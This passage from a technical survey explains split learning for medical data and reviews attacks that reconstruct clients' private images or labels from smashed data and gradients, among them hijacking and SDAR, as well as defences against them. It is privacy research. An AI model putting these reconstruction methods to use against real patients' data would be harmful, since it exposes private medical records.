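5. Alice uses this gradient to continue backwards through her own layers and updates her parameters.

Suppose Alice's layer takes two measurements of a patient, 2 and 1, and multiplies them by the weights a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1. Bob's layer has one weight, b = 1.5. The correct answer is 2, and the loss is half the squared error.

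| Who | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, forward | s = 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 2 | Smashed data 2, label 2 |
| Bob, forward | prediction = 1.5 · 2 = 3, loss = ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5 | |
| Bob, backward | gradient for b = 1 · 2 = 2, gradient for s = 1 · 1.5 = 1.5 | Gradient 1.5 |
| Alice, backward | gradients for a₁ and a₂ = 1.5 · 2 and 1.5 · 1 = 3 and 1.5 | |

With a learning rate of 0.1, Bob's weight becomes 1.3 and Alice's become 0.2 and 0.85. The prediction for the same patient is now 1.625, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.07.

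A single machine holding all three weights would compute the gradient for a₁ by the chain rule:

∂L/∂a₁ = (∂L/∂s) · (∂s/∂a₁) = 1.5 · 2 = 3.

This is the number Alice obtained. Bob can compute the first factor without the patient's measurements, and Alice can compute the second without Bob's weight. Real layers have many more weights and apply a nonlinear function, which adds factors to the product but does not change the argument. Bob has to compute the gradient for s with his old weight, because if he used the updated 1.3, Alice's gradients would be 2.6 and 1.3 and would no longer match.

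The cut layer's output need not be much smaller than the input, although it is called "smashed data". Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models*, cut a network for medical images after its second convolutional layer and the pooling that follows. Going by their layer sizes, the client sends 2,304 numbers for a 28-by-28-pixel colour image, which contains 2,352.

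### Passing the model from client to client

When several clients hold data, they take turns training with Bob, who keeps track of which client trained last. The next client copies that client's current front layers and trains with Bob on its own data. The client after it then copies the updated front layers from it, while Bob's layers stay with him throughout.

Gupta and Raskar describe two ways to pass the front layers from one client to the next. In the peer-to-peer form, Bob gives the next client the previous client's address, and the next client downloads the encrypted weights directly from there. In the centralised form, each client uploads its encrypted weights to Bob or a third-party server, and the next client downloads and decrypts them. Both forms produce the same model. To reduce traffic, the clients can all start from one random seed and pass on only the changes to the weights.

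The encryption keeps the front layers from Bob. Gupta and Raskar argue that he cannot feasibly work out Alice's inputs without those layers, a claim that later attacks tested. But every client can read the weights, so one client colluding with the server can give it the front layers that all the clients use. The relay is also slow because only one client trains at a time. *DynSL* (2026) gives this as the motivation for parallel versions.

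### The equivalence lemma and its assumption

Gupta and Raskar prove by induction that, at every iteration, the relay's network is identical to one that a single machine would have trained. The first client and Bob start with the same random weights as the single machine. If their weights match the machine's before a step, then by the chain rule they also match after it. The next client copies the front layers before it continues, so the weights still match. For optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages for each parameter, the client must also pass on those averages.

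The lemma assumes the same random weights and the same order of examples as on the single machine. The second condition is hard to meet. Ordinary training shuffles the pooled records, so a batch contains patients from several hospitals. A relay goes through all of hospital A's records, then all of hospital B's, so it is equivalent to a single machine that reads the records sorted by hospital. If the hospitals hold random shares of the same data, sorting does little harm, because each share resembles the whole. But if one hospital treats mostly cancer and another mostly fractures, the machine trains on long runs of one kind of patient.

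Suppose again that client A's loss is ½w² and client B's is ½·9(w − 1)², so the pooled loss is lowest at w = 0.9. If each client trains until its own loss stops falling, every round ends at w = 1 when B goes last, where the pooled loss is 11% above its minimum, and at w = 0 when A goes last, where it is ten times the minimum. The problem nearly disappears with very short turns. If each client takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.01, w settles between 0.899 and 0.908. But shorter turns mean more handovers of the front layers.

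Li and Lyu (2023) explain why formally in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Split Learning on Heterogeneous Data*. When all clients draw their data from the same distribution, a batch from any of them gives, on average, the gradient of the global loss, and the relay reduces to ordinary stochastic gradient descent. When their data differ, a batch gives, on average, the gradient of that client's own loss. At w = 0.9 in the example, A's gradient is 0.9 and B's is −0.9. These average to zero because the model is already at the best point, but a step on either client's gradient alone moves it away.

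Gupta and Raskar did not test this problem, because their experiments divided each dataset evenly among ten clients. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | One client with a tenth of the data | Relay | Single machine with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.54 | 99.20 | 99.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.53 | 92.43 | 92.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.03 | 66.59 | 66.47 |
| ImageNet | 27.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

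The relay matched the single machine almost exactly, and collaboration helped most on the harder tasks. *End-to-End Evaluation of Federated Learning and Split Learning for Internet of Things* (2020) dropped the same-order assumption and found that the relay fell short of pooled training on spoken commands with 50 or 100 clients, even though the recordings were evenly spread. In *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning* (2021), Madaan, Gawali and colleagues trained on chest X-rays from five sources and found that a client's score depended on whether it trained first or last in each round.

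### The load on each client

*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted the protocol to hospitals and reported how much computation each client performed. When 100 clients trained a large image network on CIFAR-10, each performed 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations under split learning, about 190 times fewer than the 29.4 trillion under federated learning.

The comparison of traffic was less one-sided. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

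| Method | Traffic per client, 100 clients | Traffic per client, 500 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | 3 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Split learning | 6 GB | 1.2 GB |

Each client held an equal share of a fixed dataset, so with five times as many clients, each held a fifth as many images. Split learning's traffic per client also fell to a fifth, while federated learning's changed much less because the model stayed the same size. Split learning therefore saves traffic when many clients each hold little data. A few hospitals with large archives could easily send more with split learning than with FedAvg.

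### Keeping the labels with the client

In the basic protocol the server receives the labels, which in a hospital may be the patients' diagnoses. Gupta and Raskar avoid this by giving the client the last layers as well as the first, so that the client computes the loss itself. Vepakomma and colleagues call this the U-shaped configuration, in which activations pass from the client to the server and back.

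Each batch now takes four messages instead of two. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) lists them in order: the client sends the smashed data, the server returns the outputs of its own layers, the client sends back a gradient for those outputs, and the server returns the gradient for the smashed data. In the small example, suppose Alice also holds a final layer with a single weight of 1. She sends 2 and Bob returns 3. She compares 3 with her private label, sends back the gradient 1, and Bob returns 1.5. The updates to the original weights are the same as before.

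The label stays with Alice, but the gradient she sends Bob depends on it. If Bob guessed that her final weight was 1, he could subtract the gradient from his output and recover the label, 3 − 1 = 2. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) shows that an honest-but-curious server can infer labels in real networks from the gradients or the smashed data.

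The U-shaped form is still used, and *LightSplit* (2026) adopts it as the more realistic setting. In *USPLIT-VQA*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images, most of them medical, with the data divided randomly among five clients. A small network of 8.5 million parameters averaged 55.7% accuracy over four datasets, compared with 52.2% under federated learning. A large pretrained network was less accurate than under federated learning, at 57.8% compared with 65.0%, but each client needed only 465 MB of memory instead of 2,720 MB.

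Splitting a network does not change its gradients, so the gap for the large network probably comes from how Syfullah and Khalil trained it. They froze the clients' input layers for the first four rounds, and they gave federated clients three passes over their data per round, while the split algorithm makes one. They report that the small network sent 5.6 MB per round, compared with 34 MB for federated learning, but this figure can't cover a full pass. Given the sizes they report, a client with a fifth of their smallest training set would send about 31 MB of image features alone.

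### Parties with different data on the same patients

In all these arrangements, each client holds the same kind of data about different people. Vepakomma and colleagues also describe vertically partitioned data, where a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory hold different data about the same patients. Neither could train the whole network, as FedAvg requires of each client, because neither has all the inputs.

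Each party trains its own front network, suited to its data, up to its own cut layer. For each batch, both send their outputs for the same patients, and the server joins each patient's outputs into one vector and computes the remaining layers. If the radiology centre sends three numbers per patient and the laboratory two, the vector has five entries. The gradient with respect to this vector also has five entries, and the server sends the first three to the radiology centre and the last two to the laboratory. The parties compute at the same time and never exchange weights, so they need no relay and their order doesn't matter.

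The parties do have to agree on which patients they share. In Romanini, Papadopoulos and colleagues' *PyVertical* (2021), a coordinator who holds the labels uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the identifiers two lists have in common. The coordinator runs it with each data owner separately, finds the people who appear in every list, and sends the result to the owners. They discard everyone else and sort their records in the same order. The owners do not learn who the other owners are, but the coordinator learns which people on its own list also appear in each owner's list, and this can be sensitive when the owners are clinics.

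Vepakomma and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of this arrangement. Ceballos, Sharma and colleagues (2020) tested it on financial data in *SplitNN-driven Vertical Partitioning*, merging the parties' outputs by taking the largest value at each position. It reached 84% accuracy on a bank-marketing dataset and 81% on a credit dataset, compared with 83% and 80% for one model with all the features. On sentences from financial news, which they divided among four parties, it reached 76%, compared with 78% for the single model.

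Every prediction also needs input from every party. Accuracy on the news sentences fell to 70% when Ceballos and colleagues left out two of the four parties at prediction time, and to 63% when they left out three. The method also fits real records poorly. *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026) describes split networks as widely adopted for such data, but notes that the parties' records often only partly overlap. According to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), very few such systems have reached real use.

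### The first medical test

Poirot, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019), in *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare*, ran what they believed was the first test of split learning on medical data. They used 9,000 fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, to distinguish normal from abnormal retinas, and 156,535 chest X-rays labelled with 14 common findings. For each dataset, they kept a quarter of the data for validation and divided the rest equally and at random among 1 to 50 simulated clients.

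The network was U-shaped. Each client trained for one pass over its data, then copied its first and last layers to the next client. For comparison, Poirot and colleagues also trained a model on one client's share alone. The table shows percent accuracy on the fundus photographs. In the one-client rows, one client holds all the training images, so these rows represent pooled training.

| Clients | Training images per client | Split learning | One client alone |
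|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,750 | 88.8 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 3,375 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 2,250 | 86.8 | 75.3 |
| 5 | 1,350 | 86.9 | 75.5 |
| 10 | 675 | 85.8 | 67.6 |
| 20 | 338 | 86.0 | 61.3 |
| 35 | 193 | 79.8 | 63.3 |
| 50 | 135 | 85.9 | 58.8 |

With 50 clients, training alone was little better than chance, while split learning stayed within three points of the result from pooled data. With two clients, split learning did no better than training alone. On the chest X-rays, Poirot and colleagues measured how reliably the model ranked patients with a finding above those without it, averaged over five findings. Split learning again did significantly better than training alone, especially with more than two clients.

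Split learning's performance on the fundus photographs ranged from 79.8% to 88.8% as the number of clients varied, with no steady trend, so the paper is generous in describing it as constant for any number of clients. Some of this variation is chance. The two one-client runs used the same data and should have given the same result, but they differ by 1.9 points and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

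The design also favoured collaboration. Poirot and colleagues cut down both datasets so that clients training alone would not already do well. A hospital with a large archive would have less to gain from collaborating. The researchers reported the best accuracy on the validation images, with no separate test set, which inflates the results of both methods. Most importantly, dividing the data at random gives every simulated hospital the same mix of patients, so the order in which they train hardly matters. The results show that split learning can make up for small datasets, but not that it works across real hospitals with different patients and scanners.

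Li, Yan and colleagues later compared pooled, federated and split training on five health datasets, again divided at random, among five clients. They used a parallel version of split learning instead of the relay. On the three image datasets, split learning was two to three percentage points less accurate than pooled training and at most 1.5 points less accurate than federated learning. On the two sets of hospital records, all three methods were nearly equally accurate.

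### Who holds the finished model

After FedAvg, every client can keep a complete copy of the global model, whereas split learning leaves no party with one. In split learning, the client has the first layers, and also the last ones in the U-shaped form, and the server has the rest. The client's part may be very small. In the network that Li, Yan and colleagues used for blood cell images, the client held 2,832 of about 235,000 parameters (1.2%).

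A hospital therefore has to send smashed data to the server for every new scan it wants to classify, and it can't classify scans if the server is offline or its owner withdraws the service. In the basic form of the protocol, the server also computes the prediction, so it sees the likely diagnosis of every new patient. The hospital keeps exposing patient information for as long as it uses the model, whereas a FedAvg client can stop sending anything once training ends.

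Gupta and Raskar require Bob, who runs the server, to keep part of the network, which protects a company that wants to sell access to its model. A hospital should settle before training starts whether it will receive the server's layers. Li, Yan and colleagues suggest that a server owner with no commercial interest in the model could give its layers to the clients after training.

Gupta and Raskar propose knowledge distillation instead. Alice and Bob run a public dataset through their joint network, and Bob trains a complete student model on the outputs. They can then share the student model. The method needs suitable public data, as FedMD does, and the student may still reveal information about individual private records, as Jagielski and colleagues found.

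## Reconstructing private inputs from smashed data

In split learning, a client sends the cut layer's outputs for every training example on every pass over its data. If the server can reconstruct the inputs from those outputs, it has the patients' scans even though no hospital sent them. Gupta and Raskar argued in 2018 that no server could feasibly do this, but later attacks have succeeded, some using a malicious server and others a server that follows the protocol.

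### The N! argument

Gupta and Raskar left a rigorous security analysis to others and offered a simpler argument in four steps:

1. Bob, who runs the server, can build a decoder for the smashed data only if Alice, the client, reveals the current parameters of her layers.
2. Alice's layers include at least one fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before it.
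3. Alice could put that layer's N units in any order without changing what the network computes. The layer therefore has at least N! equivalent arrangements, where N! = N · (N − 1) · … · 1.
4. Bob has to search through these arrangements. If the layer has 4,096 units and he tests one arrangement per second, the search will take longer than the universe has existed.

The numbers are large enough. Even 20 units would do, since 20! seconds is about 77 billion years. (The inequality that Gupta and Raskar use on the way, N! > (N/2)ᴺ, is false from N = 6 onwards, where 720 is less than 729. The correct bound, N! > (N/e)ᴺ, still grows fast enough.)

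The argument fails at step 1. Bob needs a function that turns smashed data into inputs, and he can find one without knowing Alice's parameters. Suppose Alice's layer takes two measurements and computes s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂. The formulas x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/2 recover the measurements. If Bob has the smashed data of two patients whose measurements he already knows, he can find these formulas by solving linear equations. If Alice had swapped her two units, the same calculation would have given him the formulas with s₁ and s₂ swapped, so he doesn't need to know the order of the units.

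Step 4 is also mistaken, because equivalent arrangements make Bob's search easier: any one of them would serve him equally well. A layer with 4,096 units has the same N! arrangements in ordinary training, and gradient descent reaches one of them without trying the others.

Alice is protected because Bob cannot run her layers on inputs of his choice, so he has no matching pairs of inputs and outputs to learn from. This protection disappears if one client in the relay colludes with the server, since that client can produce as many pairs as it likes. An attacker may not need many. *What Your Features Reveal*, a 2026 paper on split networks in general, describes a decoder that trains on only a few pairs, and other attacks need none.

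### Hijacking the client's layers

A malicious server can use the gradients it sends to make the outputs of the client's layers decodable. Those layers learn only from these gradients, and the client cannot see which loss produced them. The feature-space hijacking attack in *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) exploits this. The server drops the agreed task and trains the client's layers to produce outputs that it already knows how to decode.

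The server needs an unlabelled public dataset of the same kind as the private one, such as other people's faces if the clients hold faces. It does not need to know the client's architecture, its weights or even the task. It trains three networks of its own:

- The **pilot** turns an image into a vector of the same size as the smashed data.
- The **inverse network** turns the pilot's vectors back into images.
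- The **discriminator** estimates the probability that a vector came from the pilot and not from the client.

Whenever a client sends a batch, the server takes three steps:

1. It trains the pilot f̃ and the inverse network f̃⁻¹ together on public images x′, so that f̃⁻¹(f̃(x′)) comes as close as possible to x′.
2. It trains the discriminator D to give high probabilities to the pilot's vectors and low ones to the smashed data.
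3. It computes the loss log(1 − D(f(x))) for the client's smashed data f(x) and returns the gradient of this loss instead of the real one.

If the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.1 that the smashed data came from the pilot, the client's loss is −0.11. At a probability of 0.9, it is −2.30. The client lowers its loss by changing its layers until their outputs resemble the pilot's, and then the server's inverse network can decode them. The discriminator compares whole collections of vectors, so the client's vector for a face need not equal the pilot's vector for the same face. In the experiments, the two were close enough for accurate reconstructions.

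Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the handwritten characters of Omniglot, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. It needed about 1,000 batches for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 for Omniglot and 3,000 for CelebA. They cut the client's network at four depths, and a deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error.

The public data did not have to match the private data closely. CelebA consists mostly of white adults, while UTKFace, another set of faces, covers ages from 0 to 116 and several ethnicities. Using either set as the public data to attack the other raised the error very little, and with CelebA as the public set the server still reconstructed UTKFace's infants. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the public MNIST images, the server could still reconstruct it, and the error rose only slightly for every digit except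 0.

A server that wants only one fact about each person can replace the inverse network with a classifier trained on labelled public images. This attack inferred whether a face belonged to a man or a woman with more than 90% accuracy, and took fewer batches than full reconstruction.

Keeping the labels and last layers with the client, as in the U-shaped variant, does not protect against the attack, because the server can send made-up inputs to those layers and ignore the gradient that comes back. Clients also rely on the server to report how well the model is doing, so the server can keep them training for as long as the attack requires.

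In the U-shaped variant, a malicious client can also attack other clients by training a generator to produce images that the shared network assigns to another client's class. Each attempt would normally change the server's layers and spoil the attack. To keep those layers nearly unchanged, the malicious client multiplies its gradient by 0.00001 before sending it, then divides the server's reply by the same number. Pasquini and colleagues used this attack to recover typical digits and faces from a federation with ten honest clients. As in the attack on FedMD, the result is a representative image of a class, not a particular record.

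### Attacks by a server that follows the protocol

Hijacking replaces the task the clients agreed to, so they may end up with a useless model and become suspicious. An honest-but-curious server trains the agreed model while also carrying out its attack. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, which introduced the attack SDAR, compares it with the earlier attacks UnSplit and PCAT. None of the attacks in the table needs the client's weights.

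| Attack | Server | Public data similar to the client's | Client's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space hijacking | Malicious | Needed, without labels | Not needed, but helps |
| UnSplit | Honest-but-curious | Not needed | Needed |
| PCAT | Honest-but-curious | Needed, with labels | Not needed, but helps |
| SDAR | Honest-but-curious | Needed, with labels | Not needed, but helps |

UnSplit starts by guessing the client's images and layers. It adjusts the two guesses in turn until the guessed layers turn the guessed images into the smashed data that the server received. However, many wrong guesses also fit. If the client's layer is a single weight and the smashed value is 6, the input could be 3 with a weight of 2, or 2 with a weight of 3. In the SDAR experiments, UnSplit's reconstructed images were unrecognisable at every depth, and it took between 4,213 and 6,930 seconds per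 training batch, while PCAT and SDAR took less than 0.2.

PCAT exploits the server's own layers, which have trained on the client's outputs and so work well only with similar inputs. The server freezes these layers and places its own front network, the simulator, before them. It trains the simulator until the combined network classifies the public images correctly. It also trains a decoder to turn the simulator's outputs back into images, then applies the decoder to the client's smashed data. PCAT fails when the simulator classifies the public images correctly but its outputs differ from the client's, because the decoder then does not work on the smashed data.

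SDAR adds two discriminators to this design. One learns to tell the simulator's outputs from the client's smashed data, and the simulator trains to fool it. The other learns to tell real public photographs from the decoder's reconstructions of private images, and the decoder trains to fool that one. The simulator f̃ and the decoder f̃⁻¹ have the losses

L(f̃) = CE(y′, g(f̃(x′))) − λ₁ · log d₁(f̃(x′)),

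L(f̃⁻¹) = MSE(x′, f̃⁻¹(f̃(x′))) − λ₂ · log d₂(f̃⁻¹(f(x))).

Here x′ and y′ are a public image and its label, x is a private image, f is the client's part of the network and g the server's. MSE is the mean squared error between two images. Each discriminator, d₁ or d₂, gives the probability that its input is real, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights given to fooling d₁ and d₂. Unlike hijacking, which moves the client's layers towards the server's network, SDAR moves the server's network towards the client's layers, so the client receives only correct gradients.

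The main test used CIFAR-10, with half the images on the client and the other half on the server as public data. The network was a ResNet-20, which has nine blocks of layers, and the split level is the number of blocks the client holds. The table shows mean squared errors, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for the variant where the server has the labels. For comparison, a flat image in the dataset's average colour would have an error of about 0.06.

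| Split level | Client's share of the parameters | PCAT | SDAR | SDAR, architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 0.0237 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.0337 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 |
| 6 | 24% | 0.0382 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 |
| 7 | 46% | 0.0568 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 |

At level 7, the client holds 15 of the 20 layers. PCAT's images were barely better than the flat colour, while SDAR's were still recognisable, with pixels typically off by about 15% of the brightness range. SDAR's error at this level also stayed below 0.025 in the U-shaped variant, where it inferred more than 98% of the labels correctly, while PCAT's label guesses were no better than chance.

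Most of the improvement came from the simulator's discriminator. Removing it raised the error at level 7 to 0.0579, about the same as PCAT's, while removing the decoder's discriminator gave an error of 0.0234.

Cutting the network at a deeper layer did not remove the information from the smashed data. Even with the cut at level 7, the client sends 4,096 numbers for an image that contains 3,072. Doubling the number of filters in each layer increased leakage, and halving it reduced leakage, because the width of the cut layer limits how much information each message can carry.

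Half of CIFAR-10 is an ideal public dataset, but the attack also worked with less suitable ones. When the server had only a twentieth as many images as the client, the error at level 7 rose to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing ten of the 100 classes from the public data raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. Heterogeneous clients made the attack somewhat harder. On Tiny ImageNet, the error was 0.0300 for one client and 0.0419 when ten clients each held different classes. A server could probably find suitable public images to attack hospitals that hold common chest X-rays, but it might not find them for a study of a rare tumour. The public images also need labels, and they must not include classes that the client lacks.

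### Reading labels from gradients

In the U-shaped variant the client keeps its labels, but the gradients it sends back to the server still depend on them. If the client's final part of the model is only the softmax and the loss, the server can read the label directly from the gradient. The gradient for each logit is then the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for every other class. For example, if the model gives healthy, pneumonia and fracture probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the scan shows a fracture, the gradient is 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9, where the only negative entry is the one for fracture.

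A private final layer hides less than one might expect. With two classes, ill and healthy, the gradient that the server receives is

(q − y) · (w₁ − w₂),

where q is the predicted probability of illness, y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and w₁ and w₂ are the client's private weights for the two classes. The server does not know the weights, but every patient's gradient lies along the same line. Those of ill patients point one way and those of healthy patients the other. If 5% of patients are ill and the model has so far learned only that proportion, q is 0.05 for everyone. The gradients of ill patients are then 19 times as long (0.95 against 0.05), so the server can also tell which group is which. In the SDAR experiments, the client's private end was just an averaging step and one fully connected layer.

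*Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (2023) describes EXACT, in which an honest-but-curious server uses the gradients to recover private features as well as labels. The server tries possible values and looks for those that fit the gradient it received. This is practical when there are few possibilities, such as the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no answers, but infeasible for photographs. EXACT also requires the client's weights, which the server would not normally have.

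### Defences tested only against attacks

Giving the client more layers is only a partial defence, and it adds to the client's computation. Moving the split from level 4 to level 7 roughly quadrupled the client's parameters and increased SDAR's error two and a half times. At level 9, the server has only 650 parameters left and split learning no longer spares the client any work, yet SDAR's error was still falling when the experiment ended. Against hijacking attacks, extra client layers only delayed reconstruction. *Binarizing Split Learning for Data Privacy Enhancement and Computation Reduction* (2022) likewise found that an extra client layer did not reduce leakage enough to justify the added computation.

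Another defence, NoPeek, trains the client's layers to discard whatever the task does not need. Its loss is (1 − α) times the task's loss plus α times the distance correlation between inputs and smashed data, a measure of dependence that is zero when the two are independent. An attacker can respond by training its simulator with the same distance correlation penalty. The table shows how SDAR performed with this change on CIFAR-100 at level 7.

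| α | SDAR's error | Accuracy on the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.32% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.31% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.83% |
| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.31% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.57% |

*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* dismisses the defence because the reconstructions were still recognisable at α = 0.8. The results at intermediate values of α are more favourable. At α = 0.4, the reconstruction error nearly doubled while training accuracy fell by two points, though accuracy on new images could have fallen further. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did much worse. At a rate of 0.8, the error rose only to 0.0250, while training accuracy fell to 40%.

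NoPeek does not stop a malicious server, because the server controls the other part of the loss. On MNIST, Pasquini and colleagues found that a NoPeek penalty with a weight of 100 had no effect on hijacking. The penalty worked only at weights so high, up to 10,000, that the model could learn nothing useful. The server overcame even those weights by multiplying its own loss by 25. Clients could limit the size of the gradients they accept, but that would also slow honest training.

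LightSplit reduces the amount of smashed data that clients send. Before training, all the clients receive the same random matrix R, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. Each client sends Rᵀz instead of its cut-layer output z. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this can shrink each message from 4,096 numbers to 128. For example, if z had only two numbers and R combined them as 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂, the outputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both become about 2.8, so the server could not tell them apart.

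A random projection to enough dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points, so the server can still separate the classes. It can also separate two images of the same class, which a reconstruction attack needs to do. LightSplit therefore adds a loss term that draws outputs of the same class together. *LightSplit* reports that its method reduced the success of reconstruction attacks by up to seven times and traffic by up to 32 times while keeping 97.3% of the original accuracy. For five clients and 100 passes, traffic fell from 152.6 GB to 4.8 GB.

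*LightSplit* does not claim a formal privacy guarantee. Such guarantees for random projections require added noise and a single release, but split learning sends a new message for every image on every pass. The results also apply only to an honest-but-curious server. A server that hijacks training by choosing the gradients could steer useful information into the part of the output that the projection preserves.

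Tests of new defences do not always include an attacker who adapts to them. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), a defence for medical image segmentation, disguises the smashed data with a diffusion model. In its test, the attackers trained on smashed data from the first round together with the original images, which is more than a real server would have. But the test left out attacks that continue over many rounds, like SDAR's. Good results in such a test show only that the defence withstands the attackers tested.

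Clients could also try to detect hijacking and stop. Pasquini and colleagues consider this difficult, because no client has the whole network or can test it. In the U-shaped variant, the server can train a dummy network so that the client's last layers show a falling loss, while sending the client's first layers only the hijacking gradient. The SDAR researchers cite work that found tampered gradients easy to detect. A client could, for example, mislabel a batch on purpose, which should change an honest server's gradients but not a hijacker's, since those do not depend on the labels. But *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) still lists the lack of robust ways to verify training among split learning's weaknesses. Detection also does not help against SDAR, because its server follows the protocol.

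### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Clients can add random noise to the smashed data to make each message differentially private. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* argues that this would make the model useless. Differential privacy requires that replacing one image with any other barely change the distribution of the message, so the server could not distinguish an image of a cat from one of a truck.

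The argument is right for small ε. With K equally common classes and δ = 0, a prediction based on one such message can be correct at most e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) of the time. For ten classes, this limit is 23% at ε = 1, 69% at ε = 3 and 94% at ε = 5. A larger ε therefore allows a useful model, but the client sends a message about the same image on every pass, so the privacy loss accumulates. Over 20 passes at ε = 5 each, the total can reach ε = 100.

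SplitFed, a parallel version of split learning, can use a noise layer based on PixelDP. The layer hides small changes to an image's pixels rather than the replacement of the whole image, so it needs less noise. Its guarantee limits how well a server can distinguish two nearly identical images, and weakens as the images become more different. It does not stop the server from learning roughly what an image looks like.

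Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, proposed a guarantee that deals with reconstruction directly. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of the smashed data changes with the input, and it sets a minimum error for any unbiased attacker, one whose guesses are right on average. If the client sends 3x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, no unbiased attacker can estimate x with a standard deviation below 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Their training method, ReFIL, holds the leakage at a level the user chooses.

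Real attackers are usually biased, because they know something about the data. If x is a measurement that lies within about 0.1 of 1.0 for most patients, an attacker who always guesses 1.0 will beat the bound without looking at the message. SDAR's decoder has a similar advantage, since it learns what photographs look like from public images.

Encryption hides the smashed data completely. With homomorphic encryption, a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without reading them, and the client decrypts the result. Other operations, such as the nonlinear functions between layers, have to be approximated with additions and multiplications, which is slow. According to *LightSplit*, homomorphic encryption increases computation by orders of magnitude.

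An encrypted protocol can still leak data through messages it leaves unencrypted. *Split Without a Leak* (2023) found such a leak in an earlier system, where the client encrypted its smashed data and the server held a single linear layer. As in Takahashi and colleagues' proof, the gradients for a linear layer reveal its inputs, here the smashed data. The server can solve for them if the matrix of output gradients is invertible, which it can make likely by choosing a suitable batch size. The paper proposes a protocol that closes the leak.

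Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues (2026) formally prove in *CURE* that the server learns nothing about the labels. Their system is about as accurate as unencrypted split learning and runs up to 210 times faster than earlier private alternatives. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the server stores the samples and computes the first layers with encrypted weights, while the client keeps the labels and the last layers. This suits an owner of a large genomic dataset who wants to rent storage and considers only the diagnoses sensitive. The samples can be encrypted too, but this adds overhead. The proof assumes one client and a server that follows the protocol, so it does not cover a group of hospitals that train together on scans they keep in house.

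## SplitFed: training clients in parallel, and what it costs

Gupta and Raskar's relay is slow because the clients take turns. If each of 100 clinics needs ten minutes for a pass over its records, a full pass takes almost 17 hours, and each clinic's computer sits idle for 99% of that time. Passing the front layers from one clinic to the next adds to the delay. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) keeps the divided network but lets all the clients train at once, as in FedAvg.

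### How a round works

SplitFed uses two servers. The main server has the computing power and holds the back layers, while the "fed server" only averages the clients' front layers. In version 1, a round runs as follows:

1. The fed server sends every client the same front layers.
2. All clients run a batch through these layers at the same time and send the smashed data and the labels to the main server.
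3. The main server keeps a separate copy of the back layers for each client. It runs the client's smashed data through that copy, computes the loss, works backwards and returns the gradient for the smashed data.
4. Each client updates its front layers with this gradient and continues with its next batch.
5. When the clients have gone through their data, the main server averages its copies of the back layers and the fed server averages the front layers. Both weight each client by its number of examples.

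In version 2, the main server keeps one set of back layers instead of copies. It processes the clients' smashed data in random order and updates the layers after each batch. The clients still compute in parallel, and the fed server still averages their front layers.

Version 1 amounts to FedAvg with each network split between client and server. A client's front layers and the server's matching copy of the back layers form a complete network that trains only on that client's data, and averaging the two halves separately gives the same result as averaging whole networks. *DynSL* points out that moving the cut therefore changes which machine computes a layer but not the result. Version 2 is a hybrid of FedAvg and the relay, because its back layers learn from each client in turn.

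Having two servers also protects privacy, because a main server that held the front layers could use them to train a decoder. Thapa and colleagues therefore assume that the servers do not collude, and offer optional noise as further protection. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a deployment of a later variant with clients at three American universities and one in India. Its two servers ran on separate machines in Amazon's cloud, but were not necessarily under separate control. Even if they were, an attack like SDAR could still work, because it does not need the client's weights.

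### Accuracy and speed in the first tests

Thapa and colleagues divided four image datasets evenly among five clients. One of them, HAM10000, contains 9,013 training photographs of skin lesions spanning seven diagnoses. The networks ranged from LeNet, with 60,000 parameters, to AlexNet, with 60 million. The table shows the best test accuracy, in percent, that each method reached in 200 passes.

| Network | Dataset | FedAvg | Relay | SplitFed v1 | SplitFed v2 | Pooled |
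|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HAM10000 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
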